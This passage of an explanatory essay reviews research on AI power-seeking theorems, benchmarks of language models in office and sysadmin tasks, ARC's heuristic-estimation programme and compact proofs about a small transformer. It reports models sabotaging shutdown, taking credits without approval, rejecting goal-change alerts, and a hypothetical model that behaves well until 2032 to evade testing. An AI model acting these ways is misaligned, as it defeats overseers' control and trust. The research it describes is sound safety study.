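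A large world has too many orders to list, so the proof pairs them. If going left is optimal under an order, swapping the rewards of A and B makes going right optimal. The swap never turns two different orders into the same one, so each order that makes left optimal has its own partner that makes right optimal. Left therefore cannot be optimal under more orders than right. The argument works because the options on the right include a copy of the option on the left. The right also has C, which has no counterpart on the left, so going right is optimal under strictly more orders.

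Turner and colleagues proved this for any environment where the options after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options after another, provided that no third action leads to the same places. For any reward function, the first action is optimal for at least as many reorderings of that function as the second action is. This is the paper's sense of "most", which is weaker than the everyday sense because it allows ties.

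Exact copies are rare in complicated environments. Another theorem therefore compares only the states or cycles where an agent could end up. It applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. In the video game Pac-Man, touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions on Pac-Man's states, even though most of these functions have nothing to do with the game's score. If "game over" stands for shutdown, the same reasoning gives the paper's best-known conclusion, that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

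These are all counts of reward functions, not of trained networks or the systems a company is likely to build. Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

### From the theorem to a risk

To predict from this theorem that a future AI system will resist shutdown and take power from people, we need several further premises, including that training produces optimal policies. Turner and colleagues conceded that learned policies are rarely optimal but expected their main conclusions to carry over.

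The paper's appendix shows how an optimal agent's power can differ from a realistic agent's. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. The appendix also describes an environment where an optimal agent can choose among three final states if it goes right, but only two if it goes left. But reaching two of the three on the right requires finding two particular actions among 10^(10^10). A realistic agent would never find them, so it has more control if it goes left.

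The role of reward is also a problem. In training, reward is a number that affects how strongly each experience changes the network's weights. A network rewarded for finishing levels of a game may learn whatever habits led it to finish them, without aiming at reward or representing it.

Even if a network did end up pursuing some reward function, the count would predict its behaviour only if training were about equally likely to produce each reordering. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't, because designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they add that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

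The philosopher David Thorstad presses this objection much harder in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list, some crime ranks first in three-quarters of the orderings, yet he is no more likely to commit one.

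Thorstad also suggests replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions make it optimal to go there. Anyone who uses the theorem to forecast behaviour should therefore think that adding Dreamland solves the problem. But if a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. This is a serious objection to using the theorem as a forecast, because counting states ignores how much they differ.

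Thorstad is less convincing about the values trained systems will have. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A system with bad aims could easily give the same answer.

A further premise is that "power" in the paper means what readers take it to mean. Turner uses capitals for the technical quantity:

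POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over reward functions of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, and V(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from s. POWER therefore measures how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many possible goals. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1, a state that leads to n final states has a POWER of n/(n + 1). In the example above, that is 1/2 at A and 2/3 at the fork.

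The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the move to the higher-POWER state is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

Seeking POWER also includes much behavior that nobody fears. A robot that avoids breaking a vase is seeking POWER, because breaking the vase would remove options. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek POWER to save the whales. The paper suggests that optimal policies would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but only as a conjecture. The specification gap here is unusually easy to miss because the quantity in the theorem has the same name as the thing people worry about.

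### Turner's criticisms

In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of his introductory post, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning". He expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they already understood that reward is not necessarily what a trained system aims at.

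Another researcher had raised a related objection while Turner was developing the theory, arguing that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power and was the wrong thing to study. Turner replied that it made sense to start with a simplified model, as physicists do with spherical cows. He later wrote that he had been very wrong to disagree, and that his mistake had made his work much less useful.

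Turner has since warned that much of the field's vocabulary is misleading in the same way, including "power-seeking", "reward", "agent" and "optimal". "Reward", for instance, sounds like something a system wants. The complaint goes back at least to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who named the main loop of a program "understand". He suggested they call it G0034 and see whether they could convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. If Turner and colleagues had called their quantity G0034, the theorem would still be true, but readers would probably have asked for a separate argument before worrying about human disempowerment.

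Some researchers answered that people who know the technical definitions can use these words safely, and that critics should criticise faulty inferences instead. Such inferences do appear in print. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes the concern as the idea that a model can best satisfy whatever objective it has by gathering power, because, it says, citing the theorem, this maximises return averaged over all possible reward functions. But an average doesn't support a claim about every objective, and in the example above, two of the six orders favour going left. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) similarly cites the theorem's paper for the idea that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems will naturally seek power to accomplish any goal.

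### A theorem without optimal agents

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, one of his original co-authors, removed the assumption of optimality. A decision-maker is retargetable from A to B if changing some parameter can switch its choice from A to B. One of their examples takes a whole number from 1 to 6 as its parameter and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It doesn't optimise anything, but swapping 1 with any other number changes its choice from A to B, so five of the six settings lead to B. A program that always picks A is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

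For most parameter settings, a retargetable decision-maker ends up in the larger set of outcomes, and staying alive usually leads to a larger set than dying. This result doesn't require perfect agents, but it still depends on counting parameter settings, and someone could consistently choose one of the exceptions. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received during training. That is closer to what people want to know, but it doesn't determine which of those goals training will produce.

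The original theorem is still a valid reply to sceptics who argue that a machine would resist shutdown only if its builders gave it a survival instinct. The six orders above are enough to refute that as a general principle, and the theorem shows that the effect doesn't depend on one contrived example. An agent with an ordinary goal can have a reason to keep its options open, though the theorem doesn't establish whether trained systems have goals of that kind.

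The proof also helped the idea reach people who might otherwise have ignored it. One alignment researcher told Turner that they had often referred DeepMind researchers to the paper, because a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for that audience than Omohundro's essay. Its authority as a proof probably helped stronger, unproved claims spread too.

### Tests on language models

Experiments on language models can show whether trained systems behave as the informal argument predicts, though they cannot refute a theorem about reward functions. In 2025 researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to let themselves be shut down, but some sabotaged the shutdown. A follow-up found that unclear instructions could explain much of this behaviour.

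In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed a benchmark to avoid such problems. They gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one task, a model had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without approval. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

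Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut but it no longer helped with the task, its use fell by 7.6 percentage points. This suggests that usefulness affects what models do, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. But the thesis is about agents with many different final goals, and these models were all trying to finish the task they were given, so Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say the behaviour does not by itself confirm the thesis.

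Azarm and colleagues had seven models work as system administrators on a total of 2,800 tasks. An automated judge flagged 51 cases as power-seeking, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. After this review, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate partly reflects confusion, because the model started later tasks before they were assigned. The reviewers checked only a sample of the unflagged cases, so the judge may have missed some power-seeking.

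These low rates are evidence against expecting most trained systems to seek power just because most reward functions favour it. They are weaker evidence about behaviour over weeks of work, since each task allowed at most 25 turns. Newer models have also since surpassed those in both studies.

The scoring in the second study also shows how hard this behaviour is to label. Azarm and colleagues sometimes sent a security alert, with the correct code, telling a model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%. The researchers recorded the refusals as "resistance to goal modification" and left them out of the power-seeking score, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. Claude's stated reason was that the alerts looked like social engineering, because they arrived as user messages. The researchers could not send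 it a system message mid-conversation.

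## The Alignment Research Center's move from proof to heuristic estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which the theoretical computer scientist Paul Christiano founded in 2021, shares MIRI's hope that mathematics can cover situations nobody has tested. But it studies ordinary trained networks. ARC once described its work as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, the practice of proving that a program meets its specification. Its researchers still prove theorems, but they don't expect to prove that a large network is safe. They want to estimate what it will do by using heuristic arguments that a computer can evaluate.

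### Proposals and failure stories

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method produces such an AI usually depends on what networks learn, which is hard to predict. He therefore looks for a method that would work whatever they learn and is cheap enough for developers to adopt. For each method he proposes, he tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI. If he can, he drops or changes the method, even if the story is unlikely to come true.

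Suppose an AI watches the world through cameras and predicts what they would show after each plan it considers. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it may find a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows people a pleasing fake. AI assistants could point out hidden consequences to the raters, but the planning AI might have learned things during training that the assistants can't work out.

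Another proposal, imitative generalisation, is to look for a model of the world that people can understand and that predicts the camera data just as well. In Christiano's first story of how this could fail, the AI simulates everything atom by atom, and people receive a description that covers the atoms but not whether the video is a fake. When he filled in the details, the story contradicted itself, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that computer. He then replaced the atoms with concepts that were simpler but still alien to people, and could find nothing wrong with that version of the story.

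Filling in the details of a proposal, or of a story about how it could fail, can expose a contradiction, much as checking a proof can, but it can't establish that the proposal is safe. Christiano does not expect to "literally have a proof-of-safety". At best he hopes for convincing arguments and some years in which people try and fail to find a failure story, and he thinks experiments could still reveal problems after that. He guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method that passes this test. If every method fails, he hopes to find a simple hard case that explains why.

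Theoretical computer scientists also work from vague hard cases, such as a network of points in two dense clusters with only two links between them. They can always write such a case out in full, which nobody can do for a story about the world. Christiano's best precedent is early cryptography, where researchers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret. They arrived only gradually at exact definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents. He believes alignment has a precise problem of this kind that has yet to be found, but he admits that most areas of theory get past the vague stage much faster.

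The method relies heavily on judgement about what is plausible. One alignment researcher offered a story that seems to defeat every proposal, in which the AI learns a rule that works in all the circumstances its designers considered but fails disastrously in another. Christiano replied that he would want to know which rule, which circumstance and why the result is fatal, but he agreed that deciding when a story has enough detail takes discretion. Two competent people could therefore disagree about whether a proposal has failed, which seldom happens with a counterexample in mathematics.

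### The presumption of independence

Failure stories help a researcher choose between training methods, but they don't give the probability that a particular network will fail. Mathematicians often estimate quantities they can't calculate, as in the heuristic argument for Goldbach's conjecture. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether a computer could evaluate such arguments the way it checks proofs.

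Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. As in the Goldbach estimate, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is extremely hard to calculate. Under the presumption of independence, we multiply the separate probabilities of two events when we know nothing about how they are related. This gives a probability of about 1/ln²N, so we expect about N/ln²N pairs of twin primes up to N.

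The estimate needs correcting because x and x + 2 are not independent. Since x + 2 is odd whenever x is, both are odd half the time. Under independence this would be a quarter, so the estimate doubles. Neither number is a multiple of 3 in 1/3 of cases, compared with 4/9 under independence, so the estimate shrinks by a quarter. The correction for 5 multiplies it by 15/16, and the factors for larger primes get closer to 1. Together the corrections multiply the original estimate by about 1.32, and the result appears to agree with actual counts.

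The same presumption fails for x and x + 1. It again predicts N/ln²N pairs of primes, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The "probability 1" allowed for bad luck in how the primes fall, but not for a connection that the person making the estimate had missed. A proof has to rule out every such connection, so proofs are much harder to find and, for neural networks, often give only very weak bounds.

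Christiano and colleagues think the presumption works in many cases. They sampled from Wikipedia's list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments. They also apply the presumption to SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. If its outputs behave as if they were independent and random, the chance that some 256-bit input produces all zeros is about 63%.

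### What a heuristic estimator would have to do

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof or disproof. It returns "true" or "false" if the argument is valid and otherwise gives no verdict, even if every mathematician is confident of the answer. A heuristic estimator would take a statement and any number of heuristic arguments, including none, and would always return a probability, which it would revise as arguments were added. It has to consider the arguments together because one may undermine another, whereas a single valid proof settles the question. The same program could also estimate quantities, such as a neural network's average output.

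A simple estimator can be bad because its estimates are inconsistent. For example, an estimator could take proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity and return their midpoint. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) equals 1, so estimates of the four should add up to 1. The midpoint estimator gives each of them 1/2, for a total of 2.

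Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- For any proof that X is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate of X from falling below 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- An irrelevant argument does not change the estimate.
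- Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change it either.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

In 2022, researchers at the Alignment Research Center knew of no estimator that had all six properties. The properties about irrelevant arguments and unrelated quantities were also informal, so nobody could yet prove that an estimator satisfied all of them.

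The Alignment Research Center deliberately did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because a true argument can make it worse. In the case of twin primes, pointing out only that x + 2 is odd whenever x is odd doubles the original estimate. The estimate should rise by a factor of only 1.32, so doubling it leaves it further off than before. Someone who chooses which true arguments to submit might therefore be able to push an estimator in the wrong direction. A proof verifier doesn't have this weakness, because no further argument can undo a valid proof.

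### The no-coincidence conjecture

An estimator of this kind would be of little use for neural networks if there were no explanations of their behaviour to use as input. ARC expects such explanations to exist because of Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which it turned into a mathematical conjecture in 2025. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* concerns reversible circuits, which permute the strings of 3n bits. Some of these circuits have the unlikely property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

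There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros. A random rearrangement would send each of them to an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^(−n), so about 2^n of them should land there. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−2^n), which for n = 10 is about 1 in 10^445. Yet the circuit that simply flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason, since it turns the final zeros into ones. ARC's conjecture is that there is always a reason that a computer can check. More exactly, there is an efficient program V that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, such that:

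- for every circuit with the property, V accepts some explanation of moderate length;
- for 99% of random circuits, V accepts no explanation.

"Efficient" and "moderate" here mean that the running time and the length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

V may accept an explanation for a circuit that lacks the property, as long as this happens for few random circuits, so it is not a proof verifier. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would imply short proofs for a huge class of statements and which most complexity theorists think is false. DeDeo's worry about truths with only exponentially long proofs therefore doesn't refute ARC's 99% version, since a circuit could have a short explanation even if every proof were very long.

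An earlier version asked for explanations of why a circuit always outputs 1. It failed because V could have ignored the explanation and run the circuit on a few random inputs. The Alignment Research Center admits that the present version may have a similar flaw.

As of November 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had announced neither a proof nor a refutation of the computational no-coincidence conjecture. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar (2025) proposed a type of very wide network as another setting for the conjecture, because the outputs of such networks are nearly independent. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. If only proof counted as evidence, that would be a reason to drop the conjecture.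 ARC still works as if it is true, but says that a refutation might change its direction.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

ARC wants explanations mainly to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, Jacob Hilton of ARC imagines a model that checks in every conversation whether the year is 2032, behaves perfectly until then, and does something completely different afterwards. To catch it by testing, people would have to write documents that pass for ones from 2032, and a capable model might detect the inconsistencies. Someone who could read the model's internal workings might find the check without triggering the change in behavior.

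Even a failure that can occur under test conditions may be too rare to show up. A billion test runs will probably miss a failure with a probability well below one in a billion. Such a failure can still matter, because it may become far more common when circumstances change.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how understanding could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a small risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing it happen by chance would take about 10^18 samples. Estimating each probability separately would take about 3 million samples in total, and multiplying the three estimates would give 10^(−18). But this method works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

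The approach also needs a program that can recognise a catastrophe. ARC proposes using a team of AI models for this, but concedes that a more capable model might fool them. In that case, even an accurate estimate would describe how often the program reports a catastrophe rather than how often one occurs, which is another case of the specification gap.

ARC first tried low-probability estimation on small language models with one, two or four layers. In experiments from 2024, Hilton and his colleague Gabe Wu defined a "catastrophe" as the model's top prediction for the next word being one they had picked at random, such as "tree". They chose words whose true probability of being the top prediction was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured that probability by running each model about a billion times. The estimation methods were limited to about 100,000 runs.

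The best methods were black-box methods, which search for inputs that make the rare word more likely and then correct for the search. ARC's main white-box method, which uses the model's internal workings, did worse. It split the numbers in the model's final layer into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, treating the two parts as independent. Both approaches beat plain sampling. Hilton calls the distinction "a little bit arbitrary", because the black-box methods also used gradients, which are calculated from the weights. The white-box method also ignored everything before the last layer, so the result is evidence against that method but little evidence about what a fuller understanding of a network would allow. ARC responded by going back to simpler networks, where it hoped to find the best possible algorithms and prove things about them.

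### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC settled on a more concrete target. To estimate a network's average output by sampling, one runs it on 1/ε² random inputs and takes the average, so ε = 0.01 means 10,000 runs. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that understanding the network should let one do at least as well for the same amount of computing. For every type of network there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights themselves. Given the explanation, the estimator should meet three conditions for every ε:

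1. Its running time is at most a constant times 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, the same as the expected squared error of sampling.
3. It is "mechanistic".

This requirement is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network another random input, called the context, which can't be known when the explanation is written. The estimator must predict the network's average output for that context, and its error, averaged over all contexts, must match that of sampling.

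ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, the estimator must deduce its answer from the structure of the network, and may not assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network with n-bit inputs has an average output of 0, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should give 100/2^n, which is almost 0 for large n, because nothing it has deduced implies that the other inputs behave the same way. If the network does always output 1, this estimate will be badly wrong until someone supplies an explanation of why it does.

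That makes sense if the network might be deceptive, though it seems perverse as ordinary statistics. A model that waits until 2032 to misbehave gives good answers on every input that testers try, so an estimator that generalises from those answers would miss the danger. The Alignment Research Center also expects a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because trained networks have so much structure to exploit.

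ARC works with this unfinished statement because its researchers can usually agree on whether a particular algorithm counts as mechanistic. Hilton says that few borderline cases remain, but that the group can't yet state the idea in a way an outsider could check. The other two conditions are exact, and they gave ARC a way to tell whether its methods were good enough, which it had previously lacked. Anyone can run an estimator and compare its errors with those of sampling.

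The principle also states only that an explanation exists, which doesn't help if nobody can find it. ARC has a stronger version in which a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation as it goes, using about as much computation as the training itself. One reason to track training is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would not reveal its structure, but the structure might still be visible as it forms during training.

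### Theorems about random networks

ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. For the simple network from the start, f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x), one can calculate the average output exactly, without running the network, if the inputs are independent random numbers from the standard bell curve. For example, if a neuron has two inputs with weights 3 and 4, its value before the "replace negatives with zero" step follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. After that step, its average is 5/√(2π), or about 2. Multiplying the neurons' averages by W₂ gives the network's average output.

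With more layers this stops being exact, because the values that reach the next layer are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, deal with this by tracking cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The simplest cumulants are averages, variances and covariances, and higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Tracking more cumulants improves the estimate but takes longer.

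Wu and colleagues proved two theorems about networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and n neurons in each layer. The first gives an estimator with squared error of order ε² and running time of order n²/ε². Ordinary sampling achieves the same, so the result is interesting only because the method avoids sampling, a fact the theorem does not state. The second theorem cuts the running time to order n/ε² when ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², a speedup that grows in proportion to the network's width.

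These are average-case claims about random weights, and the proofs also assume that a polynomial replaces the "negatives to zero" step, which the experiments kept. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare outputs. With the computation needed for N samples, their error was sometimes under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than 1 in N.

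ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports several limits. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised them for real hardware. The researchers trained a small network using the estimates in place of samples, but it did not outperform ordinary training. They also have no method that matches sampling when the number of layers grows in proportion to the width. ARC compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, with each training step as a much harder "inductive step". In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify them.

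ARC has made less progress on trained networks. In 2025 it reported partial results for networks with one extremely wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final weights. Low-order cumulants may miss what matters in these networks, so the estimator needs extra information collected during training. ARC had worked out what that information should be, but not how to use it efficiently in every case. Outside neural networks, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several random problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has.

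In 2026 ARC announced a public contest offering at least $100,000 in prizes for better ways to predict the average activity of neurons in random networks (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd, which runs the contest, notes that ARC's own methods break down as networks get deeper. Entrants can use sampling, the weights or both within the same computing budget, according to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*.

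*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by an entrant using the name skibidi toilet (2026), describes a first contest phase with networks 32 layers deep and a budget equal to roughly 65,000 runs. Doubling every input to these networks exactly doubles the output, so the entry uses an exact formula to account for the input's length. It then estimates the average over directions by cubature, a more systematic method related to sampling. If methods like this win, the contest will produce useful algorithms but little evidence for the matching sampling principle.

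### Doubts from inside and outside

David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he no longer believed in its larger plan. He then published detailed objections, which ARC drew attention to on its own blog. One objection was that nobody has built a formal language for heuristic arguments, and that doing so would be a revolution in mathematics. He also offered the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample to the idea that every mathematical fact has a simple explanation. The conjecture states that certain very regular tables of 1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC had looked for a simple heuristic argument for it and found none.

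Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the real explanation lies in American history. An explanation of the model has to treat such facts as given. But if it also treats "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it will miss the kind of deception ARC wants to catch. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation could take as given.

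Matolcsi also doubted that an automatic search would explain the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search for the best explanation might rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never used, and run out of time before it reached anything dangerous. He put the chance that the full plan would work at about 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He still thought ARC might discover something useful along the way.

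One ARC researcher replied that a working theory of heuristic arguments would be valuable even without a complete plan for using it. After discussing the matter with others, he agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the problem of unexplained facts.

Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026. He now thinks that everything about a purely computational system has an explanation. For a chess program, one should be able to deduce how much losing the queen reduces its chance of winning against a given opponent. Only facts about the outside world, such as who Barack Obama is, would have to come from data, and the search should prefer simple ones. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it shouldn't qualify as such a fact. This draws a clearer line between what can be explained and what must come from data, but ARC has yet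 to test the idea on a trained network. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to judge it.

Other critics have wanted more experiments. Christiano largely accepted this objection when he faced it in 2021. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical research to proceed at once. One contest entrant asked for a second leaderboard with trained networks, where different techniques should work. ARC is betting that random networks have to come first. Matolcsi said he would change his mind if a single method explained several small networks trained on different tasks, which seems a fair test. ARC has not yet produced such a method.

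*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by one ARC researcher, concedes that ARC does not completely understand even one non-trivial problem about how to identify structure and use it in an estimate. It calls continued failure there "a huge red flag". ARC had also hoped to detect when a model gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons, for example because it has tampered with the cameras, but nobody had turned this goal into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC had mostly set it aside. The group had also spent very little time on what behaviour its tools should reward.

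Christiano nevertheless returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He argued that most of those methods might fail together because they depend on similar assumptions about how models generalise or on people recognising bad behaviour. Delaying AI development could add months or years, but he expected them to be chaotic, with too little human attention for ambitious new ideas. He therefore wanted a backup plan in advance, and considered ARC's the most promising.

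Two assumptions support that choice. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than even odds to the second assumption, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if training can produce a behaviour, a similar process can explain it. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, because it is now making a specific technical bet that experiments can contradict.

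## Compact proofs about a small trained network

ARC also funded the most direct test of formal proof on trained networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to pick out the largest of four numbers, then tried to prove how often each network gets the answer right, with as short a proof as they could find. Their proofs are about particular trained networks, whereas MIRI's theorems were about ideal agents and ARC's were about networks with random weights.

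Jason Gross, who led the work, came from formal verification. During his PhD, he helped verify encryption code for HTTPS, the protocol that protects web traffic, according to the podcast interview *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025). He is also a developer of Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Programmers write encryption code to carry out an algorithm they already know. A network's weights come from training, so Gross's team first had to use mechanistic interpretability to work out the network's algorithm.

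Gross told Filan that he first wanted proofs about networks. These turned out to be very hard to get, and the project became a way of measuring how well researchers understand a network. The results so far are much more encouraging for measuring understanding than for guaranteeing behaviour.

### The largest of four numbers

Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The networks are transformers, the design behind large language models, cut down to a single layer with about 8,300 weights. That layer performs one operation, called attention. It assigns each of the four numbers a share, with the shares adding up to 1, and mixes information from the numbers in those proportions.

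Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average the networks got 99.92% of all inputs right. They all used much the same method, attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attended to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so if the input is 5, 40, 41, 12, about 77% of the attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40. The network then outputs 41. Copying fails for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

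Interpretability researchers often check an explanation like this by deleting the parts of the network that it leaves out. This explanation, for example, leaves out the slight effect that the order of the four numbers has on attention. When Gross and colleagues set this effect to zero, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. This result would usually be enough to justify leaving the effect out, but it isn't enough for a proof.

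### A theorem and a calculation

Every proof in the study has two parts. One is a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a general theorem about C, which the team proved by hand:

For every network M of this design, C(M) ≤ the accuracy of M.

If C returns 0.95 for a network, that network is right on at least 95% of inputs. The proof includes the record of C's calculation, which is much longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs. They don't count the time people spend finding the proof.

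Two programs satisfy the theorem trivially. One always returns 0, a vacuous bound. The other, brute force, runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and returns its exact accuracy. A brute-force program that stopped halfway and counted every unchecked input as a mistake would prove a bound of about 50%. To prove a higher bound with the same amount of computation, C has to use some fact about how the network works.

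The theorem covers every possible set of weights, including those where the part C doesn't check lowers performance as much as possible, so C may return only a number that is correct even in that case. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case treatment "pessimal ablation". In ordinary ablation, researchers replace an unexplained part with zeros or with its average, whereas here they in effect replace it with the worst values it could take.

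The theorem is about exact real numbers, but computers round them. Researchers in Gross's former field would normally want this gap in the proofs closed. The team expected existing methods to handle rounding and left it to future work. That departs from the proof-or-nothing standard, but it was sensible because they weren't trying to learn about rounding.

### What each shortcut uses

Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies. The table gives average results over the 151 networks for some of the main strategies. "Cubic" means the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which is 64 here.

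| Strategy | Proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | about 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | about 2²⁵ |
| Best sub-cubic | 70.2% | about 2²¹ |
| The same without the averaging trick | 34.9% | about 2²¹ |
| Cheapest treatment of both attention and the direct path | 28.3% | about 2²¹ |
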